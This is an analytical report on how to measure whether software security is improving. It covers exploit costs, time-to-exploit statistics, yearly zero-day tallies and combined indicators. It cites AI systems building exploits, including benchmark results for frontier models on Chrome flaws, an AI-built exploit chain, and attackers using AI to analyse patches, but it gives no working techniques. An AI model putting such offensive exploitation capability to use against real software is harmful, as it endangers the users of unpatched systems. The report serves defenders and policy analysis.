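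Resilient Cyber also cites research in which GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of a set of known flaws at $8.80 per exploit. *The Vulnerability Curve Bent With the AI Curve* (Chaddha, 2026) cites a system called CVE-Genie that reproduced 51 percent of the published flaws from 2024 and 2025, with working exploits, for an average of $2.77 each. Both systems started from flaws that someone else had already found and described. Their targets also varied in difficulty, and many programs have nothing like Chrome's sandboxes. Adding easy targets to such a collection can lower the average cost, so the difference between $30,000 and $2.77 doesn't show that exploits have become ten thousand times cheaper.

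Benchmarks avoid this by giving every model the same targets. ExploitBench, which Bugcrowd launched in May 2026, uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and scores how far each model gets towards running its own code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos, with occasional hints from people, reached the top level on 21 flaws, while GPT-5.5 reached it on two. David Brumley, Bugcrowd's chief AI officer, warned against extrapolating the results to other kinds of software, such as web applications. Hacktron's *Security research & insights* lists a later comparison of three models, in which only GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra completed a Chrome exploit chain.

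These benchmarks keep the software fixed and change the attacker, so they measure AI progress. To measure progress in security, a researcher could instead keep the attacker fixed by saving one model, with its instructions and budget, and running it against every new version of Chrome. Human experts can't serve as a fixed attacker because they keep learning and eventually retire. But the saved model might have read about exploits for old versions during training and know nothing about new code, which would make Chrome appear to improve more than it had.

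### Better defences and cheaper attacks

Chrome's defences were improving while XBOW worked on its exploit chain. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 stable releases combined. Its AI search found a sandbox escape that had been in the code for more than 13 years. Help Net Security also reports that Google was writing new components in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, and expanding a tool that blocks a common kind of memory error in older code. Google was piloting two security updates a week instead of one, because attackers can read a fix in Chrome's public source code before users have installed it.

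By August, Chrome very likely had fewer of its old flaws and gave attackers less time to use the ones that became public. An attacker whose skills and tools had not changed would probably have found it harder to exploit than a year before. But XBOW could build a full exploit chain faster than anyone there had thought possible before language models, because its tools had improved more than Chrome's security had.

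Nobody knows whether that will last. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects that developers will eventually make AI searches for vulnerabilities part of how they write software, and that code "will be more difficult to exploit than ever" as a result. Until then, he expects lower costs to let ransomware gangs use zero-days, and groups that used to use them sparingly to use them more freely. He is chief operating officer of Google Cloud, which sells products to help companies through this period. His longer-term prediction depends on defenders finding most of the flaws that attackers' models could find, and on users installing the fixes.

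### Why speed is a different measurement

News reports often illustrate the falling cost of exploits with "time to exploit", which usually means the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first known attack that uses it. This statistic doesn't measure cost, because it is the same whether one person or forty people built the exploit in four days.

The recorded time also doesn't measure how long an exploit took to build. An attacker might finish an exploit two days after a flaw's disclosure and first use it on day 60, and a victim might notice on day 90. The recorded time will be 60 days if someone can reconstruct the first attack and 90 days if no one can. If victims got better at noticing attacks, the average could fall even if no one built or used an exploit sooner.

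Published series also disagree widely. Chaddha compiled averages from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* gives a median, which Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). Resilient Cyber describes the results of the Zero Day Clock, a dashboard by Sergej Epp, head of security at the company Sysdig.

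| Series | What it measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean time from disclosure to first observed exploitation | 63 days (2018–19), 44 (2020–21), 32 (2021–22), 5 (2023), about −1 (2024), about −7 (2025) |
| VulnCheck | Median time from publication of the CVE entry to first evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |
| Zero Day Clock | Median time from disclosure to first observed exploit | 771 days (2018), 84 (2021), 6 (2023), 4 hours (2024) |

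For 2025, Mandiant's average time of exploitation is a week before disclosure, and VulnCheck's is four months after it. Part of the difference arises because one average is a mean and the other is a median. Suppose attackers exploited one flaw 150 days before its disclosure and four others 5, 20, 30 and 60 days after theirs. The mean delay is −7 days and the median is 20. A zero-day counts as a negative delay, so a single long secret campaign can outweigh several ordinary ones and make the mean negative.

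Mandiant's mean can therefore fall because a larger share of the exploited flaws are zero-days. According to Chaddha, that share rose from 62 percent in 2021–22 to 70 percent in 2023. The mean is also sensitive to a few slow cases. Mandiant removed 15 outliers from the 2023 data, and including them raises that year's mean from 5 days to 47. The series would then have risen from 32 days to 47 before it fell below zero. Chaddha's figure of −13 days for 2026 is an extrapolation. He acknowledges the effect of the outliers but says the direction is not in dispute. His company sells an AI tool for finding and fixing flaws faster.

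VulnCheck's list includes old flaws that attackers began to use, or were first caught using, years after disclosure. Fewer than half of the 884 flaws it added in 2025 had a CVE number from that year (VulnCheck, 2026). These old flaws raise the median. They matter to anyone with unpatched machines, but they don't show how long attackers need to build an exploit for a new flaw.

The fall in the median from 120 to 80 days is a smaller change than it seems. VulnCheck listed nearly 500 newly exploited flaws for the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited about 200 of them within 31 days of publication, and only about 50 more between then and the median at day 80. With so few flaws in that range, the median can move by weeks if a few dozen are exploited somewhat earlier or later.

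VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found that attackers had exploited 28.96 percent of the 2025 flaws on or before the day the CVE entry came out, up from 23.6 percent in 2024. The share fell back to 23.43 percent in the first half of 2026. The CVE date is only a proxy for when defenders learn about a flaw, since a developer may announce it earlier. Still, the figures don't support deSouza's claim that the window between disclosure and exploitation "has already largely vanished", at least for the typical flaw on VulnCheck's list.

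The Zero Day Clock shows by far the steepest fall, from more than two years to four hours. If it groups flaws by year of disclosure, the grouping itself causes some of that fall. By 2026, a flaw disclosed in 2018 could have a recorded delay of 771 days or even 2,000, but one disclosed in December 2024 could not reach 771 days until 2027. The recent years are therefore missing the flaws that attackers will exploit slowly, and their medians will rise as those cases come in.

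This might also explain why the Clock classes 67.2 percent of exploited flaws in 2026 as zero-days, almost three times VulnCheck's share, even though VulnCheck's list is one of the Clock's sources. Early in a year, the only exploited flaws from that year are those that attackers exploited quickly. The Clock's milestones also don't match its medians. Its milestones show the time to exploit falling to one week in 2026, but its median for 2024 is already four hours.

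The Clock also draws on XDB, VulnCheck's index of published exploit code. Published code is a poor proxy for an attack, because much of it doesn't work. VulnCheck counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers and attributed much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of it non-functional or misleading. If a series counted published code as exploitation, its time to exploit would fall whenever people published more code, even if the code didn't work.

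A simple count of flaws exploited soon after publication avoids some of these problems. The number exploited within 31 days stayed at roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, while the number of published flaws grew considerably. Infosecurity Magazine reports that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. If exploits had already become easy for ordinary attackers to build, the count would probably have grown. But the half-year ended before XBOW built its chain with a public model, and defenders may not yet have noticed some of the attacks.

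## What do yearly counts of zero-days caught in use show?

Detection affects both how quickly attackers seem to exploit flaws and how many they seem to exploit. In the best-known yearly counts of zero-days exploited in the wild, Google recorded 20 for 2019 and 90 for 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that attackers used more than four times as many zero-days in 2025, because the counts leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

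### How a zero-day gets onto the list

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, began tracking zero-days in July 2014 and published its list, *0day "In the Wild"*, in May 2019. The list includes a flaw if someone detected it in real attacks on users while neither the public nor the product's maker knew about it. The team took its cases from public sources and covered only the kinds of product it studied itself.

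Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which compiles the tally today, covers a wider range of products and counts any flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public. If a customer reported the router flaw to the manufacturer in March, attackers started using it in April, and the patch came out in May, GTIG would count the flaw, but Project Zero's definition would exclude it because the manufacturer knew about it before the attacks began. GTIG also assigns each flaw to the year it became public, even if the attacks began long before.

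There were other compilers between these two. Stone (2023), in *The ups and downs of 0-days*, published the 2022 figures from Google's Threat Analysis Group (TAG). Mandiant kept a separate count, which Google Cloud published. TAG and Mandiant then combined their work, and Raynel (2024), in *Record rise in zero-day vulnerabilities exposed in Google-Mandiant report*, gives the first joint figures. Paganini (2025), in *Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracked 75 actively exploited zero-day flaws*, gives the joint figures for 2024, and Charrier and colleagues give the latest ones.

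| Year | Project Zero, then TAG | Mandiant | Joint count as first published | Joint count, latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 22 (half-year figure doubled) | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 28 | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 25 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 22 | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 12 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 20 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 25 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 58, later 69 | 81 | 106 | 100 or fewer |
| 2022 | 41 | 55 | 62 | 63 |
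| 2023 | – | – | 97 | 100 |
| 2024 | – | – | 75 | 78 |
| 2025 | – | – | 90 | 90 |

Google has published four different totals for 2021, ranging from 58 to 106, and seems to have changed the figure again since. Charrier and colleagues call the 100 zero-days of 2023 a record, which can be true only if Google has lowered the 106. Continuing TAG's counts with the joint count would make zero-days appear to more than double, from 41 in 2022 to 97 in 2023, but the joint count itself rose by a little over half.

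Revisions by the same compiler are much smaller. The joint figures for 2023 and 2024 each grew by three, and the 2025 figure of 90 will probably grow a little too. But two compilers can disagree even about whether the count rose or fell. In 2020, Mandiant's count fell while Project Zero's rose from 20 to 25.

### Used, detected, disclosed

A zero-day appears in the tally only if attackers use it, somebody detects the attack, and somebody says so publicly. The tally is therefore a product of three numbers:

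zero-days recorded = zero-days used × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose attackers use 200 zero-days in a year. Defenders detect half of them, and 60 percent of those become public as exploited flaws, so the yearly count is 60. A few years later, attackers use 150. Defenders detect 75 percent of them, and 80 percent of those become public, so the count is 90. The count has risen by half even though attackers are using a quarter fewer zero-days, because it now includes 60 percent of them instead of 30 percent.

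Nobody knows the values of any of the three. Stone (2020), Project Zero's first yearly review, points out that if all defenders stopped looking, the tally would fall to zero. Something close to this seems to have happened with Android. From July 2014 to the end of 2019, nobody publicly reported catching an Android zero-day exploit. Researchers learned of the list's only Android entry for that period from documents. During the same years, brokers raised their top offers for Android exploit chains from $100,000 to $2.5 million, so somebody was presumably using them.

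Over half of the zero-days caught in use in 2019 were in Microsoft products. Stone thinks this is mostly because defenders have spent longer building detection tools for Windows, and because Microsoft lets other companies install theirs. Detection also depended on a few people. One Google researcher, Clément Lecigne, received credit for seven of that year's zero-days, and without him the tally might have been about a third lower. The security company Kaspersky received credit for another four.

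An attack can be detected without being disclosed. Someone who catches it may report the flaw to the software's maker as an ordinary bug, or the maker may know about the attack and publish the patch without mentioning it. The flaw then gets a CVE entry but is left off the list of zero-days.

### The jump of 2021

Project Zero's count of zero-days caught in use rose from 25 in 2020 to 58 in 2021. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, attributes most of the increase to defenders detecting and disclosing more zero-days, rather than to software becoming less secure or attackers using more of them.

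The best evidence that the yearly count can rise without more attacks comes from a change in disclosure. Apple began marking exploited flaws in its security notices in November 2020, and Android followed in January 2021. Anonymous reporters submitted 12 of the 2021 zero-days. They would probably not have gone public themselves, so without the new labels the count would have been 46 instead of 58. Apple and Google chose when to start labelling, so an increase in attacks can't explain these 12 additions.

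The evidence on detection is weaker. The number of people and organisations credited with finding a zero-day doubled from 10 to 20, and the number of zero-days that companies caught in their own products rose from 5 to 17. These increases could mean that more people were looking, but more people would also have come across a zero-day if attackers had used twice as many.

If we leave out the zero-days that companies found in their own products and the 12 anonymous reports, 20 remain for 2020 and 29 for 2021, which is still an increase of 45 percent, though the numbers are small. Some of the increase may be a real rise in use, since Stone also believes attackers had been investing more in zero-days for several years.

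The pandemic may have made 2020 a poor year to compare with. Google Cloud suggests that it interrupted companies' reporting and left defenders with less capacity to detect attacks. This would explain the dip in Mandiant's series, but Project Zero's series has no such dip.

The next year TAG's count fell from 69 to 41, and Stone warned against treating this as a clear win for security. One reason for caution is that attackers don't always need a zero-day. Some iPhone exploit chains known by 2020 broke into the browser through already public flaws. If users are slow to install patches, attackers can save their zero-days for harder targets, and the count can fall even though just as many people get hacked.

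Stone also looked at how the exploits of 2021 worked, which may be better evidence about security than their number. If zero-days had become hard to build, attackers would have needed new kinds of flaw and new ways to exploit them. But only two of the 58 seemed novel. One was an exploit for Apple's message app that impressed even Project Zero, and the other was the sandbox escape used with it. The rest relied on flaws and methods similar to those researchers had already published. Detection biases this evidence too, because defenders are more likely to recognise an attack that looks like an old one. Still, old methods were good enough for dozens of successful attacks.

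### What one entry stands for

The tally counts flaws, and one attack can use several. Charrier and colleagues note that several exploit chains discovered in 2025 contained three or more flaws, which inflated the count. Suppose defenders catch every zero-day that spyware makers use against phones. If the spyware makers run ten campaigns, each with a chain of two zero-days, the tally is 20. The phones' developers then add mitigations, so that a chain needs four zero-days and the spyware makers can run only eight campaigns. The tally rises to 32 because the phones became harder to break into.

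The count also depends on how much of an exploit chain defenders recover. In earlier years they sometimes found only one of the vulnerabilities in a chain. In 2025 they found more complete chains, which Charrier and colleagues give as one reason zero-days in mobile operating systems rose to 15, from 9 in 2024.

Careless patches also add entries to the count. In 2018 attackers were exploiting a flaw in Internet Explorer, Microsoft's old browser, of a type that a Google Project Zero researcher had already found there several times. Microsoft patched the flaw, but the same attackers came back with a variant. The patch for the variant didn't work properly, and neither did the next one. By early 2020 this type of mistake had produced four CVE entries. Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) reports that a quarter of the 2020 zero-days were closely related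 to flaws already public. In such cases a higher count does indicate worse security, because attackers could reuse most of their earlier work.

The number of victims doesn't affect the yearly count. In 2025 criminals used one or two zero-days in Oracle's business software to steal data, and sent extortion emails to executives at many organisations. Each of those flaws adds one to the count, the same as a flaw that a spy agency used against a single diplomat.

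### Where did the browser zero-days go?

Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the zero-days of 2025, or at most eight. For 2021, Project Zero listed 25 browser zero-days out of 58: 14 in Chrome's code base, 7 in Safari's and 4 in Internet Explorer. The share fell partly because Google now counts a wider range of products, but that can't explain why the number of browser zero-days also fell by at least two thirds.

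Charrier and colleagues offer two explanations: browser makers have made their products harder to exploit, and attackers have become better at hiding. In terms of the identity, either fewer browser zero-days are in use or defenders detect a smaller share of them.

Some details favour hardening over concealment as the explanation for the fall in browser zero-days. Google's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* credits a Chrome defence called MiraclePtr with preventing attackers from exploiting use-after-free flaws, the most common kind in the 2021 list. Attackers who escaped a browser's sandbox in 2025 always went through the operating system or the hardware, never through a general flaw in the sandbox, as one would expect if the sandbox had become hard to break. Concealment also fits poorly with the phone figures. Spyware companies attack both browsers and phones, so if better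 concealment explained that fall, defenders should also have found fewer phone flaws and fewer complete exploit chains, but they found more of both. Google says these companies have become more careful about hiding, yet in 2025 it attributed more zero-days to them than to traditional state espionage groups for the first time.

Attackers may still have become better at hiding browser exploits in particular. A web page can deliver an exploit to one chosen visitor and then disappear, while a phone keeps a malicious image until someone deletes it. Hardening probably explains a good part of the decline, but the exact share is unknown.

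The total did not fall as browsers became harder to attack. Products made for organisations, such as firewalls and business software, accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days caught in use in 2025, or 48 percent, the highest number and share so far. Almost half of those 43 were in security and networking products, where Charrier and colleagues often found basic mistakes, such as failing to check input. As some products improved, attackers seem to have moved to others that had not.

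The mix of flaws also changed. Memory corruption accounted for 39 of the 58 zero-days of 2021, or 67 percent, and about 32 of those of 2025, or roughly 35 percent. Safer languages and better mitigations could explain the drop, but so could attackers choosing firewalls, which they can often break into by simpler means.

Yearly totals for particular attackers are even harder to interpret. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean state groups in 2024 and none in 2025. The groups may have stopped using zero-days, or Google may have failed to detect the ones they used or to recognise who was using them.

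### The rise in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, covers both n-days and zero-days among flaws disclosed since January 2025. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. At that rate, 2026 would end with about 130 zero-days, well above the record of 100.

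GTIG says that the growth came mainly from n-days. Greig reports that GTIG suspects attackers are using AI to compare a patched program with the old version, work out what the patch fixed, and attack people who haven't installed it. But the published averages suggest that n-days account for only about half of the growth. Eleven zero-days a month for eight months is 88, which leaves about 53 n-days among the 141 flaws, or 6.6 a month. In 2025, 90 of the 127 exploited flaws were zero-days, which leaves 37 n-days, or about three a month. The monthly rate of n-days therefore doubled, but zero-days and n-days each rose by about three and a half a month.

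All of the growth in exploited flaws was in those that Google rates as high-risk, which rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months of 2026. Less dangerous exploited flaws held steady at 8.25 a month, with 99 in 2025 and 66 in the eight months of 2026.

This makes a real rise in use more likely than it was in 2021. If defenders had only become better at noticing attacks, they should also have noticed more attacks through less dangerous flaws. Attackers also had more high-risk flaws to choose from. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that disclosures of these rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. However, Google assigns the ratings itself, and an analyst may rate a flaw as more dangerous after seeing attackers use it. GTIG also warns that with so few exploited flaws, one busy group of attackers or one company's patch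 schedule can change a month's count.

ITPro also quotes Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who was struck by how little the zero-day figure had moved. He suggests that AI models either aren't yet good enough to find many important zero-days, or are finding them for spy agencies and brokers who keep them hidden. He thinks the second explanation is less likely, because so many researchers are using AI to look for the same flaws. His argument depends on how often two searchers find the same flaw, and estimates of that differ widely.

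### Four counts of exploited flaws

Attackers exploited only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, according to GTIG. VulnCheck put the share for the first half of the year at 1.4 percent, six times as high. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which CISA maintains for the US government, and a list kept by the security company Flashpoint give different counts again. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) compares these two lists.

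| List | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | January–June | 82 | 14 |
| GTIG | January–August | 141 | 18 |
| Flashpoint | January–June | 239 | 40 |
| VulnCheck | January–June | 495 | 83 |

CISA's list is the shortest because the agency is the most cautious. WithSecure's *Time to next exploit* (2025) suggests that CISA accepts evidence only from a restricted set of trusted sources. Attackers have almost certainly used any flaw on the list, though critics call the list incomplete. It doesn't record whether a flaw was a zero-day, so it can't replace Google's tally.

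VulnCheck's percentage is about six times GTIG's, mostly because VulnCheck lists 4.7 times as many exploited flaws a month. The remaining factor of 1.3 comes from the number of disclosed flaws that each divides by, which the percentages imply is about 7,600 a month for GTIG and 5,900 for VulnCheck. GTIG's disclosure count is higher because its period includes July and August, when disclosures passed 10,000 a month. Attackers had had at most two months to exploit those flaws, which lowered GTIG's percentage further.

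VulnCheck counts more exploited flaws than GTIG partly because its list includes old ones. About 30 percent of its 495 flaws had been public for more than a year when the first evidence of exploitation appeared. GTIG counts only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the period it studied. In 2025, VulnCheck added 884 flaws, about seven times GTIG's count of 127. Only about 420 of the 884 had a CVE number from 2025, and counting only those reduces the ratio to a little over three.

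Most of the remaining difference is probably because VulnCheck and Google see different kinds of attack. VulnCheck draws on many outside sources, 79 of which were the first to report at least one exploited flaw in the first half of 2026. Patchstack, which specializes in WordPress, was first to report 70 flaws, more than any other source. A third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list are in software for managing websites, mainly WordPress add-ons. VulnCheck counts an automated attack on a small shop's website as exploitation, but Google's analysts may never learn of it.

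These shares are not good measures of progress, nor do they give the chance that attackers will ever exploit a given flaw. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) shows its share falling from 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 1.4 percent a year later. The number of exploited flaws rose over that year, but CVE entries rose faster. GitHub's staff lowered the exploited share without making anyone safer when they assigned CVE numbers to their backlog of old flaws.

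### Why the July reports saw no surge

VulnCheck's July report found no surge in exploitation, two months before Google announced that exploitation was growing fast. VulnCheck's data stop at the end of June, before the months with the most disclosures. Insurance data are similar. CIR Magazine's *AI drives rise in vulnerability disclosures* (2026) reports Beazley Security figures showing that disclosures rose by 36 percent in the second quarter, while additions to CISA's catalogue rose by 10 percent.

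Timing is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If attackers had exploited flaws at the 2025 rate through June, GTIG would have recorded about 63 by then, and the other 78 would have had to come in July and August, at almost four times that rate. The increase more probably began earlier and was hard to see in VulnCheck's longer list. GTIG recorded about seven more flaws a month than in 2025, or 42 more in half a year. VulnCheck's 495 is 53 more than half of its 2025 total. The two increases are similar in number, but VulnCheck's was 12 percent and GTIG's was almost 70 percent.

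The lists differ on flaws that attackers exploit early. VulnCheck counted roughly 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, about the same as in similar periods of 2025 (194) and 2024 (196). Its count of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication fell from about 21 a month in 2025 to 19, while Google's count of zero-days rose. One possible reason is that VulnCheck measures from the CVE entry and Google from the patch. If someone patches an add-on in March, attackers exploit the flaw in April and the CVE entry appears in May, VulnCheck counts the flaw as exploited before publication, but it doesn't meet Google's definition of a zero-day. Publishing CVE entries sooner would remove such cases from VulnCheck's count.

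### Do attackers prefer the flaws that AI finds?

Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws in the July report, or 1.3 percent, compared with 1.4 percent of all flaws. VulnCheck found no sign in the data that AI-found flaws are more likely to attract attackers.

With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.7 to 2.2 percent. The comparison is also uneven, because the overall share of 1.4 percent includes attacks on flaws that had been public for years. If VulnCheck had counted only attacks within a year of publication, that share would have been about 1 percent, or about 0.5 percent if it had counted only those in the first month. If most of the AI-found flaws are recent, attackers may be exploiting them more often than other flaws of the same age.

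Google's data give a reason to expect this. Half of the flaws that GTIG thinks AI found allow remote code execution, compared with 26 percent of the others. GTIG attributes this largely to people directing AI systems at the most sensitive software. For example, an AI agent built by Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products. Attackers had the same reasons as the researchers to be interested in those products, and one group was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups were using it by the end of the first week.

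The list of AI-found flaws is incomplete. CVE entries have no standard label for them, and flaws in cloud services often get no entry. Anthropic claimed 23,019 findings from its programme, but by July VulnCheck could match only 126 to CVE entries, and attackers had exploited one of those. This is mildly reassuring about the 126 but is little evidence about the rest, since attackers can't learn about a flaw from a patch that doesn't exist yet.

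### Estimating what everyone missed

Comparing two lists of exploited flaws can in principle show roughly what share has been detected, a method biologists also use to count fish. VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines as bait, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers exploit 61 of the 495 flaws on its list. Only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalogue. If the 61 are representative of all exploited flaws, CISA lists about a fifth of the total, and its 82 additions imply a total of about 420.

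VulnCheck had already listed 495, so the estimate is too low. Chance could explain the error, since the overlap is only 12, but both lists probably also over-represent flaws that many attackers use. The method works even less well for the zero-days in Google's tally. Bait catches attackers who scan the whole internet for vulnerable machines, and an intelligence agency with a zero-day for a few dozen chosen offices has no reason to try it on other servers.

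## Can several indicators together show what none shows alone?

Each indicator discussed so far can change for reasons unrelated to security, but those reasons differ between indicators. For example, new buyers raise the price of exploits without affecting how many flaws developers publish. Comparing indicators may therefore rule out explanations that a single indicator cannot.

The table shows which way each of five changes would move four indicators if nothing else changed. Exploit cost here means the cost to attackers who use the best current tools.

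| Change | CVE count | Broker price | Exploit cost | In-use tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers write fewer flaws | Down, slowly | Up, until buyers give up | Up | Down |
| Defenders search harder | Up, then down | Ambiguous | Up | Ambiguous |
| Attackers want more exploits | Little change | Up | Little change | Up |
| Exploits become cheaper to build | Little change | Down | Down | Up |
| Defenders detect more attacks | Little change | Ambiguous | Little change | Up |

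If programmers write fewer flaws, searchers eventually have fewer to report, though this takes years because many of the flaws in use are old. Exploit builders also take longer to find a usable flaw, so their costs and prices rise and attackers use fewer zero-days.

When defenders search harder, the CVE count rises, then falls back as old flaws run out. Exploit developers lose more unfinished work to patches, which raises their costs. Exploit prices could rise or fall, because an exploit that costs more to build also stops working sooner, which makes it worth less to buyers. The zero-day tally could also move in either direction, because attackers have fewer zero-days to choose from but use them up faster.

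More demand for exploits raises prices and the number of zero-days in use, but it barely affects the CVE count because buyers keep their flaws secret. When exploits become cheaper to build, prices fall and more attackers can afford them. The CVE count usually rises too, because the tools that build exploits also find flaws. Better detection raises the number of zero-days detected in use but barely changes the CVE count, since even the 90 zero-days of 2025 are a tiny share of nearly 48,000 CVE entries. Its effect on price is unclear, because owners lose their exploits sooner but then need replacements.

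### Telling improvement from its imitations

The most useful pair of indicators is the price of exploits and the number of zero-days attackers use. Higher demand for a product normally raises both its price and the quantity sold, while a product that becomes harder to make rises in price and sells less. If exploit prices rise while attackers use fewer zero-days, exploits have probably become harder to build. If both rise, higher demand is the simpler explanation.

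Combining indicators can still mislead. Suppose that several governments start buying exploits, and that attackers also become much better at hiding. Prices rise because of the new buyers, and the tally falls because defenders miss more attacks. Both changes look like improved security, even though the software is the same as before. Only exploit cost would reveal the error, because it would not have changed, but it is also the indicator with the least data.

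A CVE count can also fall simply because defenders have stopped looking for flaws. In that case exploits should get slightly cheaper, because fewer patches interrupt the people building them. If the CVE count falls while exploit cost rises, programmers are probably writing fewer flaws. New mitigations also raise exploit cost, but they leave the CVE count about the same, and can even raise it by forcing attackers to chain more vulnerabilities together.

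Several changes usually happen at once, and there are more possible causes than indicators. In 2026 the CVE count doubled, criminal exploit prices held steady, exploits became cheaper to build and the tally rose. More intensive searching for vulnerabilities and cheaper exploit building, perhaps with some extra demand, can explain all four results. That explanation could hold whether programmers had become slightly more careful or slightly less, so the four indicators together don't show which happened.

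### Browsers

Browsers are the best product family for testing whether combining indicators helps. From 2021 to 2025, browser zero-days in the tally fell from 25 to at most eight. Over roughly the same years, Crowdfense raised its maximum offers for phone exploit chains, some of which start in the browser. Both trends fit browsers becoming harder to exploit. They would also fit better concealment combined with more demand, but new defences such as Chrome's MiraclePtr give an independent reason to prefer the first explanation.

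The pattern changed in 2026. Google searched Chrome for vulnerabilities much more intensively, which made exploits harder to build, while AI tools made them easier to build. XBOW's six-day exploit chain suggests that the AI tools had the larger effect, at least for a skilled team. If ordinary attackers can do the same, browser zero-days should become more common in the tally again.

### When attackers change targets

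It is harder to judge whether software as a whole is becoming more secure, because attackers can choose what to attack. Suppose an intelligence agency wants to break into 20 offices a year, and each break-in costs $100,000 through the browser or $150,000 through the firewall. The agency uses browsers until better defences raise the browser cost to $400,000, then switches to firewalls. The yearly count of browser break-ins falls from 20 to zero and the firewall count rises from zero to 20, so the total doesn't change. Attacking a browser now costs four times as much, but breaking into an office costs only one and a half times as much, because the agency can still get in through the firewall for $150,000.

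The total therefore doesn't show the improvement in browsers, but the browser tally alone can also mislead, because it can fall when browsers are no safer. If firewall makers became careless and the cost of that route fell to $50,000, the agency would also abandon browsers. Prices help to distinguish the two cases, because an agency that leaves browsers when firewalls get easier to attack no longer needs browser exploits, so their price should drop. The rise in phone offers is some evidence against this explanation for the browser decline.

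Attackers can switch victims as well as products. Healey and Jain cite figures from the Cyentia Institute, a security data research firm, in which companies with revenues above $1 billion were a third less likely to have an incident than in 2008, while small businesses were twice as likely. Criminals may have moved to businesses that can't afford much protection. But small businesses also do far more on computers than they did in 2008, which gives criminals more to attack even if they never deliberately changed targets.

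### Healey and Jain's framework

Healey and Jain try to judge whether defenders are winning overall anyway. They define winning as a lasting shift in advantages from attackers to defenders across the whole of cyberspace. They ask what defenders would expect to observe if that were happening, then look for data that companies and governments already publish. The table summarises the framework as of July 2025.

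| Part | What they would expect if defenders were winning | How the data had moved |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: attackers' operations | Attackers use harder methods, often change methods and infrastructure, cannot reuse old flaws, and need more and costlier zero-days; defenders notice them sooner and without outside help | Mostly better |
| Threat: attackers' organisations | Lower profits, mergers, less trust between groups, trouble recruiting | Perhaps better, but mostly anecdotes |
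| Vulnerability: software | Flaws are less severe, less exploitable and more varied; users patch sooner; less critical software runs without security updates | Better |
| Consequence: incidents | Fewer incidents, stolen records, attacks that hit thousands of victims at once, and threats to national security | Mostly worse |
| Consequence: costs | Lower losses per incident and in total, fewer catastrophes, fewer deaths | Mostly worse; no solid data on deaths |

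The largest improvement in the threat data is in how long intruders go unnoticed. Mandiant's figure fell from more than 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches and the security company SecureWorks also found large falls, and the falls remain after allowing for ransomware gangs, who eventually announce themselves. IBM found a much smaller decrease. These figures leave out intruders who are still unnoticed, so they are weak evidence about the best-hidden attacks. Verizon also found that attackers had shifted to harder methods since 2021, and that about 25 percent fewer breaches depended on tricking a person.

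For software, Healey and Jain cite data from Cobalt, a penetration-testing company that customers hire to attack their systems. The median time its customers took to resolve serious flaws fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 in 2024, and the share of its findings that were serious fell from 20 to 11 percent. Google halved the number of memory-safety flaws in Android. Healey and Jain also report that average exploitability, an estimate of how likely attackers are to use a given flaw, fell by 50 percent between 2020 and 2025. An article published by Aspen Digital puts the fall at nearly a third, apparently from the same source. But the CVE catalogue also gained thousands of trivial entries that no attacker wants, which would itself lower the average.

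The framework leaves some areas for later, including hardware, industrial control systems and the internet's core infrastructure.

### Are trends enough?

The exact values in these data are often wrong. Healey (2024) argues in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence* that this matters less than it seems. A central banker who sees inflation rise from 6 percent will act to lower it whether the new figure is 7.6 or 7.8. Schneier (2025), in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, quotes Healey's summary, "trends are what matter, not specifics". Healey and Jain add that policymakers can be more confident when several sources with different data support the same conclusion.

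An indicator with errors can still show the right trend if the errors stay the same. If victims always report a quarter of incidents, a fall from 400 incidents to 200 will appear as a fall from 100 reports to 50. But if the share they report rises, reports can go up while incidents fall, as can happen with the zero-day tally. Several sources can show the same false trend if the same change in reporting affects all of them. Inflation can be tracked more reliably because statisticians decide which prices to collect, while nobody collects a planned sample of break-ins.

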